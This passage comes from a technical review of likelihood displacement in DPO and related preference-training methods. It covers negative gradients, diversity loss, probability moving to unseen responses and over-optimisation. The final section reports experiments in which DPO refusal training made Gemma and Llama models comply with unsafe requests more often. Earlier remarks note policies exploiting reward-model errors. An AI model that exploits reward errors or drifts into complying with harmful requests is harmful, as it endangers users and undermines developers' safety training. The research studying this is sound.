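| Both, with correct answers weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers nearly matched the full methods at pass@1 on MATH and preserved the model's pass@256 score, whereas training only on correct answers lowered the pass@256 score by 5.7 points. The AIME figures at pass@256 are less informative because each of the competition's 30 problems counts for 3.3 points.

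A second experiment used Qwen3-4B with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Penalizing wrong answers raised the model's pass@1 score on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it scores with the mode on. Reinforcing correct answers alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, so penalizing its mistakes was enough to bring it out.

These results don't show that preferred responses should become less likely. Pass@1, the model's total probability of giving a correct answer, averaged over problems, rose by 12.5 points on MATH. Correct answers as a group therefore became more likely, although individual correct answers may have become less likely.

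Fresh samples also provide two protections that DPO on fixed pairs lacks. Training penalises only mistakes the model still makes, so it stops pushing down a wrong answer once the model stops writing it. If a different wrong answer then becomes common, the model will write it and the next update will push it down too. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps on wrong answers alone, but not in the version that gave correct answers a weight of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size, and a model whose next most likely answers are worse might gain less.

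### Lazy likelihood displacement

Penalising wrong answers can make correct ones less likely, or keep them from becoming much more likely, even when the model writes all of them itself. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rewards or penalises each one relative to the group's average. The paper calls it lazy likelihood displacement, and defines it as occurring when the log-probability of a correct answer falls, or rises by less than a small threshold. Those small rises don't count as displacement in DPO.

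For each question, the researchers started from the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. Many of these answers barely became more likely, and some became less likely. When the researchers ignored the wrong answers, the gains were usually much larger, though for a few questions they were smaller.

The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30. The wrong answer had the right list of primes but left out 29 at the last step, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token of this answer equally, including those in steps it shared with correct answers. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) gives independent evidence that wrong answers contain useful steps. SFT on only wrong answers from a strong reasoning model greatly improved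 a 14-billion-parameter model, although SFT on correct answers worked better.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer by how much penalising it is expected to lower the likelihood of the correct answers. The score combines how similar the token is to those in the correct answers in its hidden embedding and in the model's prediction error. Tokens above a threshold receive a reduced penalty or none. In the one-update test, this increased the likelihood gains of correct answers on every question. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO, in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The evidence that NTHR improves performance is weaker than the evidence that it raises likelihood. Most of the 0.8-point gain, for instance, comes from one additional AIME problem.

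The same experiments support still pushing down wrong answers to some extent. Training that ignored wrong answers generally raised the likelihood of correct answers the most, but the resulting model averaged 39.8, compared with 41.1 for GRPO and 41.9 for NTHR. About half of the difference from GRPO again comes from one AIME problem.

*ANCORA* (2026) offers another explanation for the effect. A model can give a vast number of wrong answers, but GRPO penalises only the few in its sample, and it penalises each much more heavily than if training covered them all. The model then learns to avoid those particular answers instead of wrong answers in general. This limitation is more severe in DPO, which typically has one rejected response per pair, and DPO also penalises whole responses. None of these experiments used DPO, so they don't show how much either mechanism contributes to displacement in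 DPO.

Lazy displacement can become much more serious in long tasks. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, correct responses became steadily less likely while the reward kept rising. Their likelihood then fell sharply, the updates became very large and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so training repeatedly penalised good searches.

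The remedy in this case was a likelihood anchor, a penalty that applies only when one of the model's actions in a response with an average or better reward loses likelihood, and only to the tokens responsible for the drop. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.350, the best result before collapse, to 0.480. The anchor also limits how far each update can move the model, which could itself stabilise training, so part of the gain may not come from protecting correct responses.

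## The argument that a moderate fall makes answers more varied and better

A likelihood anchor can stop training from collapsing, but making preferred responses as likely as possible is not necessarily best. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that chat models did best when the likelihood of preferred responses was neither very high nor very low. They think a model that keeps less closely to the preferred responses writes more varied answers and copes better with new prompts. If the likelihood falls too far, the answers get worse.

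### Win probability and likelihood

Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings of its main hyperparameter. The hinge loss stops separating a pair once the preferred response leads by a fixed amount, and it includes a term that penalizes making that response less likely than it was under the reference model.

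In the test, the models answered 433 private prompts. A reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the two scores into a win probability.

The win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo rose and then fell as the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred responses increased. A quadratic curve had a typical error 24% smaller than a straight line's for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but these improvements are large, removing over 40% of the line's squared error. The pattern was similar against four other competitors, including GPT-4o. The best checkpoints also weren't the ones that gave preferred responses the highest likelihood and rejected responses the lowest.

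The points on these plots come from different losses, settings and stages of training, so they differ in more than likelihood. Some checkpoints with a high likelihood may have had too little training, and some with a very low likelihood may have had too much. The same curve would appear if quality depended on how far a model had moved from the reference model and likelihood only tracked that distance. Fairly weak models wrote many of UltraFeedback's preferred responses, which could also explain why a very high likelihood went with worse answers.

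The results are somewhat less certain because a reward model judged the answers, and reward models can give higher scores for features that matter less to people. Shi and colleagues checked one such feature, length, and found no significant linear correlation between likelihood and answer length (−0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model). But a linear test can miss a relationship that rises and then falls, which is the shape they found for win probability.

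Variety is also an odd explanation for a higher win probability, because the reward model scored one answer per prompt and a model gained nothing from being able to give others. Variety and win probability could still rise together if answers that fit their prompts more closely share fewer stock phrases.

### Experiments that move the likelihood

Shi and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training with DPO plus an SFT loss on the preferred responses. They tried three values of β and four weights for the added loss. The win probability barely changed when the SFT loss had little effect on the likelihood of preferred responses, and the models didn't reliably improve when it raised that likelihood. On the private dataset, 35B runs with similar likelihoods also had similar win probabilities and similarly varied answers throughout training.

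These runs are better evidence than the pooled plots because they compare models with the same β. They suggest that a higher likelihood isn't always better, but they don't completely isolate the effect of likelihood, since an SFT loss also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, whatever their quality.

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, build on this work and control displacement in another way. They start from SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and rewards a response according to its average log-probability per token. If p is the typical probability of a token in the response (the geometric mean), their reward is

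r = β (1 − p^(−α)) / α.

As α approaches zero, this reward becomes SimPO's, β log p. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with values of α from −2 to 2 and kept the other settings fixed. The likelihood of preferred responses fell furthest when α was near zero and less at both extremes. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at a slightly positive α, where the likelihood fell less than under SimPO but more than at the extremes.

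With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change raised the win rate from 42.1% under SimPO to 45.4%. Both methods moved the model about equally far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, so staying closer to the original model doesn't explain the gain.

This supports the view that a moderate fall works best, here in a different model family and with on-policy pairs. But α also affects the size of the gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In a worked example by Gupta and colleagues, that gradient is 1.26 at α = 0 and about 0.00000002 at α = 2. A model trained with a large α may therefore do worse because it learned less from its pairs, rather than because its preferred responses stayed likely.

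### Factual recall

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions with short reference answers. Shi and colleagues interpret this as better memorisation of factual patterns, which may reduce variety.

Part of the difference comes from the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference and penalises extra words. Asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. A model with a middling likelihood answered that Dakar is the capital of Senegal, on the Atlantic coast of West Africa. This was also correct, but it scored 8.7% because only one of its 22 scored words matched the reference.

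To check for this, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the 7B models' answers to Natural Questions were correct. Scores rose overall, but models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood still did better. Some of the loss in recall therefore seems real, although the comparison also pools runs that differ in other ways. This result is a reason not to judge displacement only by win rates on open-ended prompts, where a fluent answer can score well despite a factual mistake.

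### Two signs that the fall has gone too far

Shi and colleagues looked for measurements that would tell a developer when to stop. Both concern the ten most likely next tokens. One is the entropy of their probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With base-10 logarithms, H is 1 when all ten tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token has a probability of 1. In the following made-up example, the probabilities of the ten tokens sum to 1, and training steadily lowers the probability of the token from the preferred response.

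| Stage | Token from the preferred response | Main alternative | Eight other tokens, in total | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Moderate fall | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Large fall | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The preferred token's probability falls throughout, but entropy rises while the alternative token catches up, then falls once the alternative dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as win probability. The later drop in entropy fits the squeezing effect, in which probability concentrates on the model's most likely tokens, but the early rise does not.

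A fall in entropy can't show whether the new most likely token is worse. If the alternative in the table were a synonym of the preferred token, entropy would change in exactly the same way. In some 7B runs on the private dataset, entropy also rose again later, and win probability recovered with it.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. Suppose it drops from 0.98 to 0.90 at every position. If the model samples from its full distribution, the chance that a 20-token sentence contains at least one token outside the top ten rises from 33% to 88%. Shi and colleagues warn that such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer.

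In the hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback, entropy kept rising while the top ten tokens lost probability and the answers got worse. This pattern didn't appear on the private dataset with either model, so there is less evidence for it than for falling entropy. The sampling method also matters, because the models in these tests chose only from the smallest set of likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability. A token from outside the top ten could therefore appear only where the top ten held less than 75%.

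Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, or using both measurements to adjust the weight of an SFT loss during training.

### Different kinds of variety

The claim that a lower likelihood makes answers more varied seems to contradict a large body of work in which preference training makes them less varied. Much of the conflict comes from the word "varied", which can refer to at least three things:

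- Variety across prompts is how much a model's answers to different prompts differ from each other.
- Variety for one prompt is how much its answers differ when someone asks the same thing repeatedly.
- Token entropy is how evenly the model spreads probability over the next token.

A model that always recommends Lisbon when asked for a holiday destination, and always gives the same recipe when asked for soup, varies its answers between prompts but not when the same prompt is repeated. If it words the Lisbon recommendation differently each time, its token entropy may still be high. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) criticises token entropy because it doesn't capture differences in meaning. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) similarly argues that raising the sampling temperature often changes only the wording.

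Shi and colleagues found that a lower likelihood went with more variety across prompts, which they measured by counting distinct sequences of one to five words and correcting for length. They used token entropy as a substitute for sampling several answers to each prompt, which would take more computation. The two measures eventually diverged in the DPO and IPO runs, where entropy began to fall while variety across prompts kept rising. Shi and colleagues interpret the extra variety at that stage as irrelevant or nonsensical words.

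### Repeated answers to one prompt

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, directly measured how varied a model's answers to one prompt were. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. More than 10% of the people were named Astrid. They then trained the model with several methods, including DPO on pairs that preferred correctly formatted answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

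| Training | Valid answers | Different first names, as a share of valid answers | Number of different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,551 | 30.5% | 1,386 |
| SFT | 9,958 | 22.2% | 2,209 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 9,925 | 23.0% | 2,278 |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 11.6% | 1,161 |
| Online DivPO | 9,980 | 52.0% | 5,194 |

After DPO on fixed pairs, the model produced more different names than the original model did. The share of different names fell, but that comparison is misleading because the trained model gave more than twice as many valid answers, and names repeat more often in a larger sample. The loss of variety under online DPO is much clearer, because the model produced fewer different names despite giving over twice as many valid answers. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that in online training, a model whose answers become less varied also gets less varied training data.

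DivPO, the paper's method, keeps the DPO loss and changes only how pairs are chosen. It uses rare answers of acceptable quality as the preferred responses and common answers of poor quality as the rejected ones. The large difference between the last two rows shows that the variety a model keeps depends heavily on its training pairs, even when the loss is the same.

Other experiments also find less variety among answers to the same prompt after DPO. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had language models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts and found that DPO reduced variety more than any other training stage in OLMo and OLMo 2. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7B Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and reported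 the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct model, which had more variety left after SFT. SFT caused the largest drop in both models, even though it raises the likelihood of the responses it trains on. The variety of responses to one prompt can therefore shrink whether training raises or lowers the likelihood of preferred responses.

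Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct word sequences, using the same length-corrected measure as Shi and colleagues but on repeated answers to one prompt. This measure stayed level or rose while the meanings converged. On a story-writing task, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A rise in distinct word sequences, such as the one Shi and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence of more varied ideas. The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), both show a loss of variety over the training stages of OLMo-2-7B.

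### More variety or better answers

Variety can include bad answers, and removing them may be an improvement. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures variety with and without regard to quality. On creative writing, it compares SFT models with DPO versions of the same models. The DPO versions were more varied in wording, by 1.12 standard deviations, but less varied in ideas, by 1.61. When well-written answers were given more weight, the DPO versions scored higher by 0.96. On programming tasks, the corresponding difference was small and not statistically significant.

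This is partly compatible with Shi and colleagues' argument, because DPO can give users a wider choice of good answers. But the choice widens because more of the answers are good, even as the ideas in them become more alike.

Whether the narrowing matters depends on how people use the model. The final Olmo 3 models won more than 97% of story-writing comparisons with the base model despite having much less variety for each prompt, so someone who wants one good story loses little. But low variety reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, though the Think model already answered 93% correctly on its first attempt.

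More variety can also accompany either better or worse answers, depending on the loss. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compares several methods related to DPO. In some, changing the loss to increase entropy lowers the win rate, while in others, variety and win rate both improve up to a point as one parameter of the loss increases.

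## The objection that DPO does not control where probability goes

The DPO loss has no term for unseen responses, so training can bring the loss close to zero while nearly all the probability moves to responses that nobody has rated. Cho objects in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that minimising the loss need not make the responses in the dataset much likelier than an arbitrary sequence.

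### How the loss can vanish

For a single pair, the DPO loss equals

For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and dispreferred response y⁻, the DPO loss is L = log(1 + 1/R^β), where R = ( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) / ( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ). The loss depends on the policy π only through R, so it falls whenever R rises. This can happen even when both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of y⁻ falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose must then go to other responses, and the loss on this pair does not determine which ones.

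The loss approaches zero as R grows, and R grows whenever the rejected response loses a larger fraction of its probability than the preferred one, even if both probabilities approach zero. In this made-up example, β is 1, and at each stage the preferred response loses 90% of its probability and the rejected one loses 99%.

| Preferred | Rejected | All unseen responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 |
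| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.967 | 0.095 |
| 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.997 | 0.010 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 0.9997 | 0.001 |

By the last row, the model writes the preferred answer three times in 10,000, and the loss is about 700 times smaller than at the start.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that such policies are among the minimisers of the DPO loss. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that the model has a separate parameter for each response, and that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the loss reaches its minimum only as R goes to infinity in every pair, whatever the value of β. The rejected responses must end with zero probability, but the preferred ones only need a probability above zero. The remaining probability can go to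 any response that nobody rejected, including degenerate text. Fisch and colleagues describe this as an unusual form of overfitting, in which the model almost never writes anything like the preferred responses it was trained on.

The first assumption is close to reality, since many datasets have one judgement per pair. The second is less realistic because a language model, despite having far more parameters than a dataset has pairs, uses the same parameters for every response. The theorem also identifies the policies that minimise the loss, not the one that training finds. If each response has its own score, training on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely, just as it does for one-word answers with a fixed hidden embedding. Training then moves away from the degenerate minimum, so any fall in the preferred response's likelihood must come from shared parameters.

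Fisch and colleagues show how this can happen in a "bag-of-words" model, which gives each word one score and ignores word order. DPO training raises the scores of words that appear more often in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "clear", "vague" and "answer", the preferred response is "good clear answer", and the rejected response is "good vague answer". Training raises the score of "clear" by some amount t and lowers that of "vague" by the same amount.

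| t | "good clear answer" | "good vague answer" | "clear clear clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.75 |

The preferred text's probability rises slightly at first, but most of it then shifts to a text that repeats the one word found only in the preferred text. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the preferred text's probability falls throughout training in such cases, and that the text loses probability faster when it closely resembles the rejected one. A real language model's predictions depend on context, so it can separate the pair in other ways.

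### Why the KL penalty does not prevent this

The KL term in the RLHF objective would penalise such a policy, because it is measured on the responses the trained model generates. The DPO loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair.

In the second row of the first table, the loss is 0.095 no matter how the 0.967 probability is divided among the unseen responses. If they gain in proportion to their reference probabilities, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.8. If all 0.967 goes to one response that the reference model would write once in a million attempts, the divergence is about 13.

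Changing β doesn't solve the problem. A loss of 0.095 requires R to be 10 when β = 1 and 10 billion when β = 0.1. But on pairs with a single judgement, the loss keeps falling as R grows under either setting. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches a degenerate solution but can't change which solution it approaches. In practice, a developer has to rely on a low learning rate or early stopping.

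Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy RLHF can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by RLHF. In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and raters prefer the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has a DPO loss of zero. RLHF can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

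That example relies on raters who always prefer the same response. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) instead assume that DPO's implicit rewards are nearly correct, on average, for responses that the reference model writes. Suppose the reference model writes only two of three possible responses, the best policy gives those two probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 1. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01, both probabilities are about 1% too low, and the missing 0.01 goes to the third response. Because the reference model never writes that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

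The result is less extreme in practice because language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. If the third response had a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, that 0.01 of probability would add about 0.95 to the divergence. This is still a large penalty for a small error, and the DPO loss would not reflect it.

Unlike DPO, RLHF guarantees a limit on how far the best policy can diverge from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the best policy's KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. This is because the reference model has no KL penalty, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference model, which is at most 2R′. When Song and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, DPO ended with a KL divergence of 44.9, compared with 27.1 when they added a KL penalty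 on the model's own samples.

### Evidence that poor answers gain probability

According to *3D-Properties* (2024), DPO training typically lowers the rejected response's likelihood much faster than it changes the preferred one's, gradually comes to only suppress the rejected response, and makes unseen responses more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports a shift towards unseen responses, and attributes the rejected response's dominance in training to the shape of the logarithm. If the rejected response is a tenth as probable as the preferred one, a small absolute change in its probability affects the loss ten times as much as the same change in the preferred one's. This explanation is incomplete because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probabilities directly, and the softmax function largely cancels the extra sensitivity.

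A shift towards unseen responses does harm only if those responses are worse. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts and eight possible responses, one of them correct for each prompt. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one wrong, unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for RLHF also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty stopped the policy from exploiting these errors.

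Their most dramatic result comes from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. They trained Code Llama 34B, an open programming model, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the dataset. For each problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the researchers submitted up to ten that had passed the public tests. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After one pass of DPO, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

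In this case probability clearly went to bad answers, and on a large scale. But Xu and colleagues did not report the likelihoods of the correct solutions, so the result doesn't show how much displacement contributed. PPO also had an advantage, because its training used the results of running tests on the model's own programs. DPO did much better on ordinary conversations, where GPT-4 rated the DPO model's answers better than the SFT model's in 53% of comparisons and worse in 16%.

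In a smaller experiment, Rafailov and colleagues could track every response because a small recurrent network chose among three actions at each of three steps, giving only 27 possible sequences. They ran SFT on three of these, then trained on a single preference between two of them. One comparison fixes one difference between log-probabilities and leaves the other 25 independent differences free, so many policies have the same loss. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to a few unseen sequences, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

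Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, and in one run the preferred sequence kept a large share. The outcome under this loss therefore depended partly on chance. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data by using only one comparison.

### Over-optimisation

If DPO moves probability to unseen responses that are increasingly unlike the reference model's, quality should eventually suffer. The same paper by Rafailov and colleagues found this when it compared the win rates of its Pythia summarisers with their KL divergence from the reference model. A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted the results well:

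win rate = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump but not this exact formula.

Models trained with a small β, which allows more divergence from the reference model, often did best after only a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse as that divergence kept growing. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends for Gemma 2 2B and for a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

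Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick one from well after the win rate peaked.

DPO's lack of control over unseen responses may not be the cause of this decline. RLHF shows a similar decline, because training eventually moves the policy toward responses that its reward model scores too highly. DPO models can also exploit simple patterns in the data, such as a preference for longer answers. Response length explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller Pythia models and in those kept closer to the reference model. But correcting for length did not remove the decline, so length can't be the whole explanation.

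### Failure with unlimited data

More comparisons would seem to be the obvious answer. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, argue that DPO can go wrong even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. In statistics, an estimator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can match the truth. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards can't match every possible reward function. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then chooses the implicit rewards r̂ that minimise

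Σ n(y, y′) × KL( true win probability of y over y′ ‖ win probability implied by r̂ ),

where the sum runs over all pairs and n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares y with y′. If the model can't fit every pair, the result depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain most often.

Their example has three responses, labelled here "good", "best" and "poor", with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the probability of "good" only by lowering that of "best". The table shows the exact results for β = 1 when the dataset contains only one kind of comparison.

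| Policy | Good (2) | Best (3) | Poor (1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing good with poor | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing good with best | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Best for the RLHF objective | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns to rank "good" above "poor", but the average reward still drops below its starting value. Adding a few comparisons with "best" would change little, because the more frequent pairs would outweigh them. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have the same single parameter, but it would score each value of θ by the responses the model generates at that value, so the average reward could not end up below the reference model's.

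A model with billions of parameters could easily separate these three responses, so the example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. But it does show that DPO can fail for reasons other than scarce or noisy data.

### How an unseen answer can rightly gain

Song and colleagues accept that DPO generally controls unseen responses poorly, but argue that a fall in the likelihood of both trained responses can be desirable. If responses share features, a comparison between two mediocre responses can carry information about a better one outside the data. They illustrate this with three responses with two features each: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward weights printed in the paper make the first response the best, but the argument works if the two weights are swapped, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

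The dataset compares only the first two responses, and raters nearly always prefer the second. Training on these comparisons shifts the model's weight from the first feature to the second. The third response has even more of the second feature, so its probability increases the most. With β = 5 and equal initial probabilities, the results are as follows.

| Response | Reward | Before | After DPO |
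|---|---|---|---|
| First (rejected) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Second (preferred) | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Third (unseen) | 10 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Both trained responses lose probability to a better answer, and the result is exactly the best policy for the RLHF objective.

This requires a coverage condition. Write φ(y) for the list of a response's features and Σ for the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the responses in the dataset. For every policy the model can represent, the average of

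φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y)

over the responses that policy writes must stay below some finite constant. The expression is small for combinations of features that are common in the data, and it has no finite value for a feature that never appears there. In the example, it is 2 for each of the two trained responses and 10 for the unseen one, so the data cover the third response, but less well. Raters reveal only differences in reward, so the differences between paired responses must also span the differences that separate them from unseen ones.

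Without shared features, the condition is much harder to meet. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's guarantee then needs "global coverage": no policy may make any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. The amount by which the trained policy can fall short of the best one grows in proportion to C. For a policy that always writes a response with a reference log-probability of −100, C must be at least e^100, or about 10^43, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

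Experiments with artificial data tested the difference. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both made preferred responses less likely and the best response more likely. In another, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though their rewards were random. Plain gradient descent with a separate score for each response, starting from uniform probabilities, would not cause this rise, so the rise probably depends on other details of the set-up.

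### What separates good extrapolation from bad

Coverage alone doesn't make extrapolation safe. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with C = 3, but DPO still lowers the average reward. This doesn't contradict the guarantee from Song and colleagues, because that guarantee also assumes accurate implicit rewards, which the one-parameter model in the example can't provide.

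Both examples arrange three responses along a line. In Song and colleagues' example, the model learns that moving from the first response to the second is an improvement, and the third lies further in the same direction. In the other example, "poor" lies between "good" and "best", so learning to move from "poor" towards "good" also means moving away from "best". The training step helps when quality keeps rising in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, and it harms when that trend reverses or quality depends on something else.

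As in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the pairs alone don't show which case applies. Nobody can check the condition directly for a language model, because the model learns its own features and those features may not correspond to quality. Programming may be a difficult case, since a correct program and a wrong one can differ by a single character.

How far training moves the model also matters, because a direction that works for a short step can fail over a long one. In the bag-of-words example, adding a little weight to "clear" helped the preferred text, but adding a lot replaced it. The rise and fall of win rates as KL divergence increases fits this pattern.

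If DPO moves probability to bad responses, new comparisons that include those responses can correct it. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and safety judgements. With fixed pairs, DPO produced safe answers 71.8% of the time. When the model wrote new responses in each round and a reward model labelled them, the rate reached 99.9% after four rounds, though the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses from the fixed data raised the rate to 80.8%, so poor data accounted for part of the problem.

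Fresh pairs did not help in programming. On APPS, another set of coding problems, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts after SFT, 34.2% after DPO on labelled programs it had generated itself, and 44.4% after PPO. The labels came from running tests and were almost perfect, so wrong labels can't explain the drop. But when the model found no correct program for a problem, the preferred response was a solution from the dataset, so some of the pairs were partly off-policy.

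## The evidence that displacement can weaken refusals

With long responses, researchers usually can't tell whether the answers that gain probability are better or worse than those that lose it. Safety training makes the comparison easier, because nearly every answer to a dangerous request either refuses or complies. Razin and colleagues therefore used it to test whether displacement can do harm when answers are longer than one word. They trained two chat models purely to refuse unsafe requests, and both began to comply more often.

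### Training two models to refuse

Razin and colleagues trained two models released in 2024, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests, and discarded 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled answers. They used 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts, for training and kept the others for testing.

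Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, so all pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one. Choosing at random in these cases led to similar results. The models then trained on the data for one epoch using DPO with β = 0.1. The table gives refusal rates on the training prompts and the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

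| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Change in preferred log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

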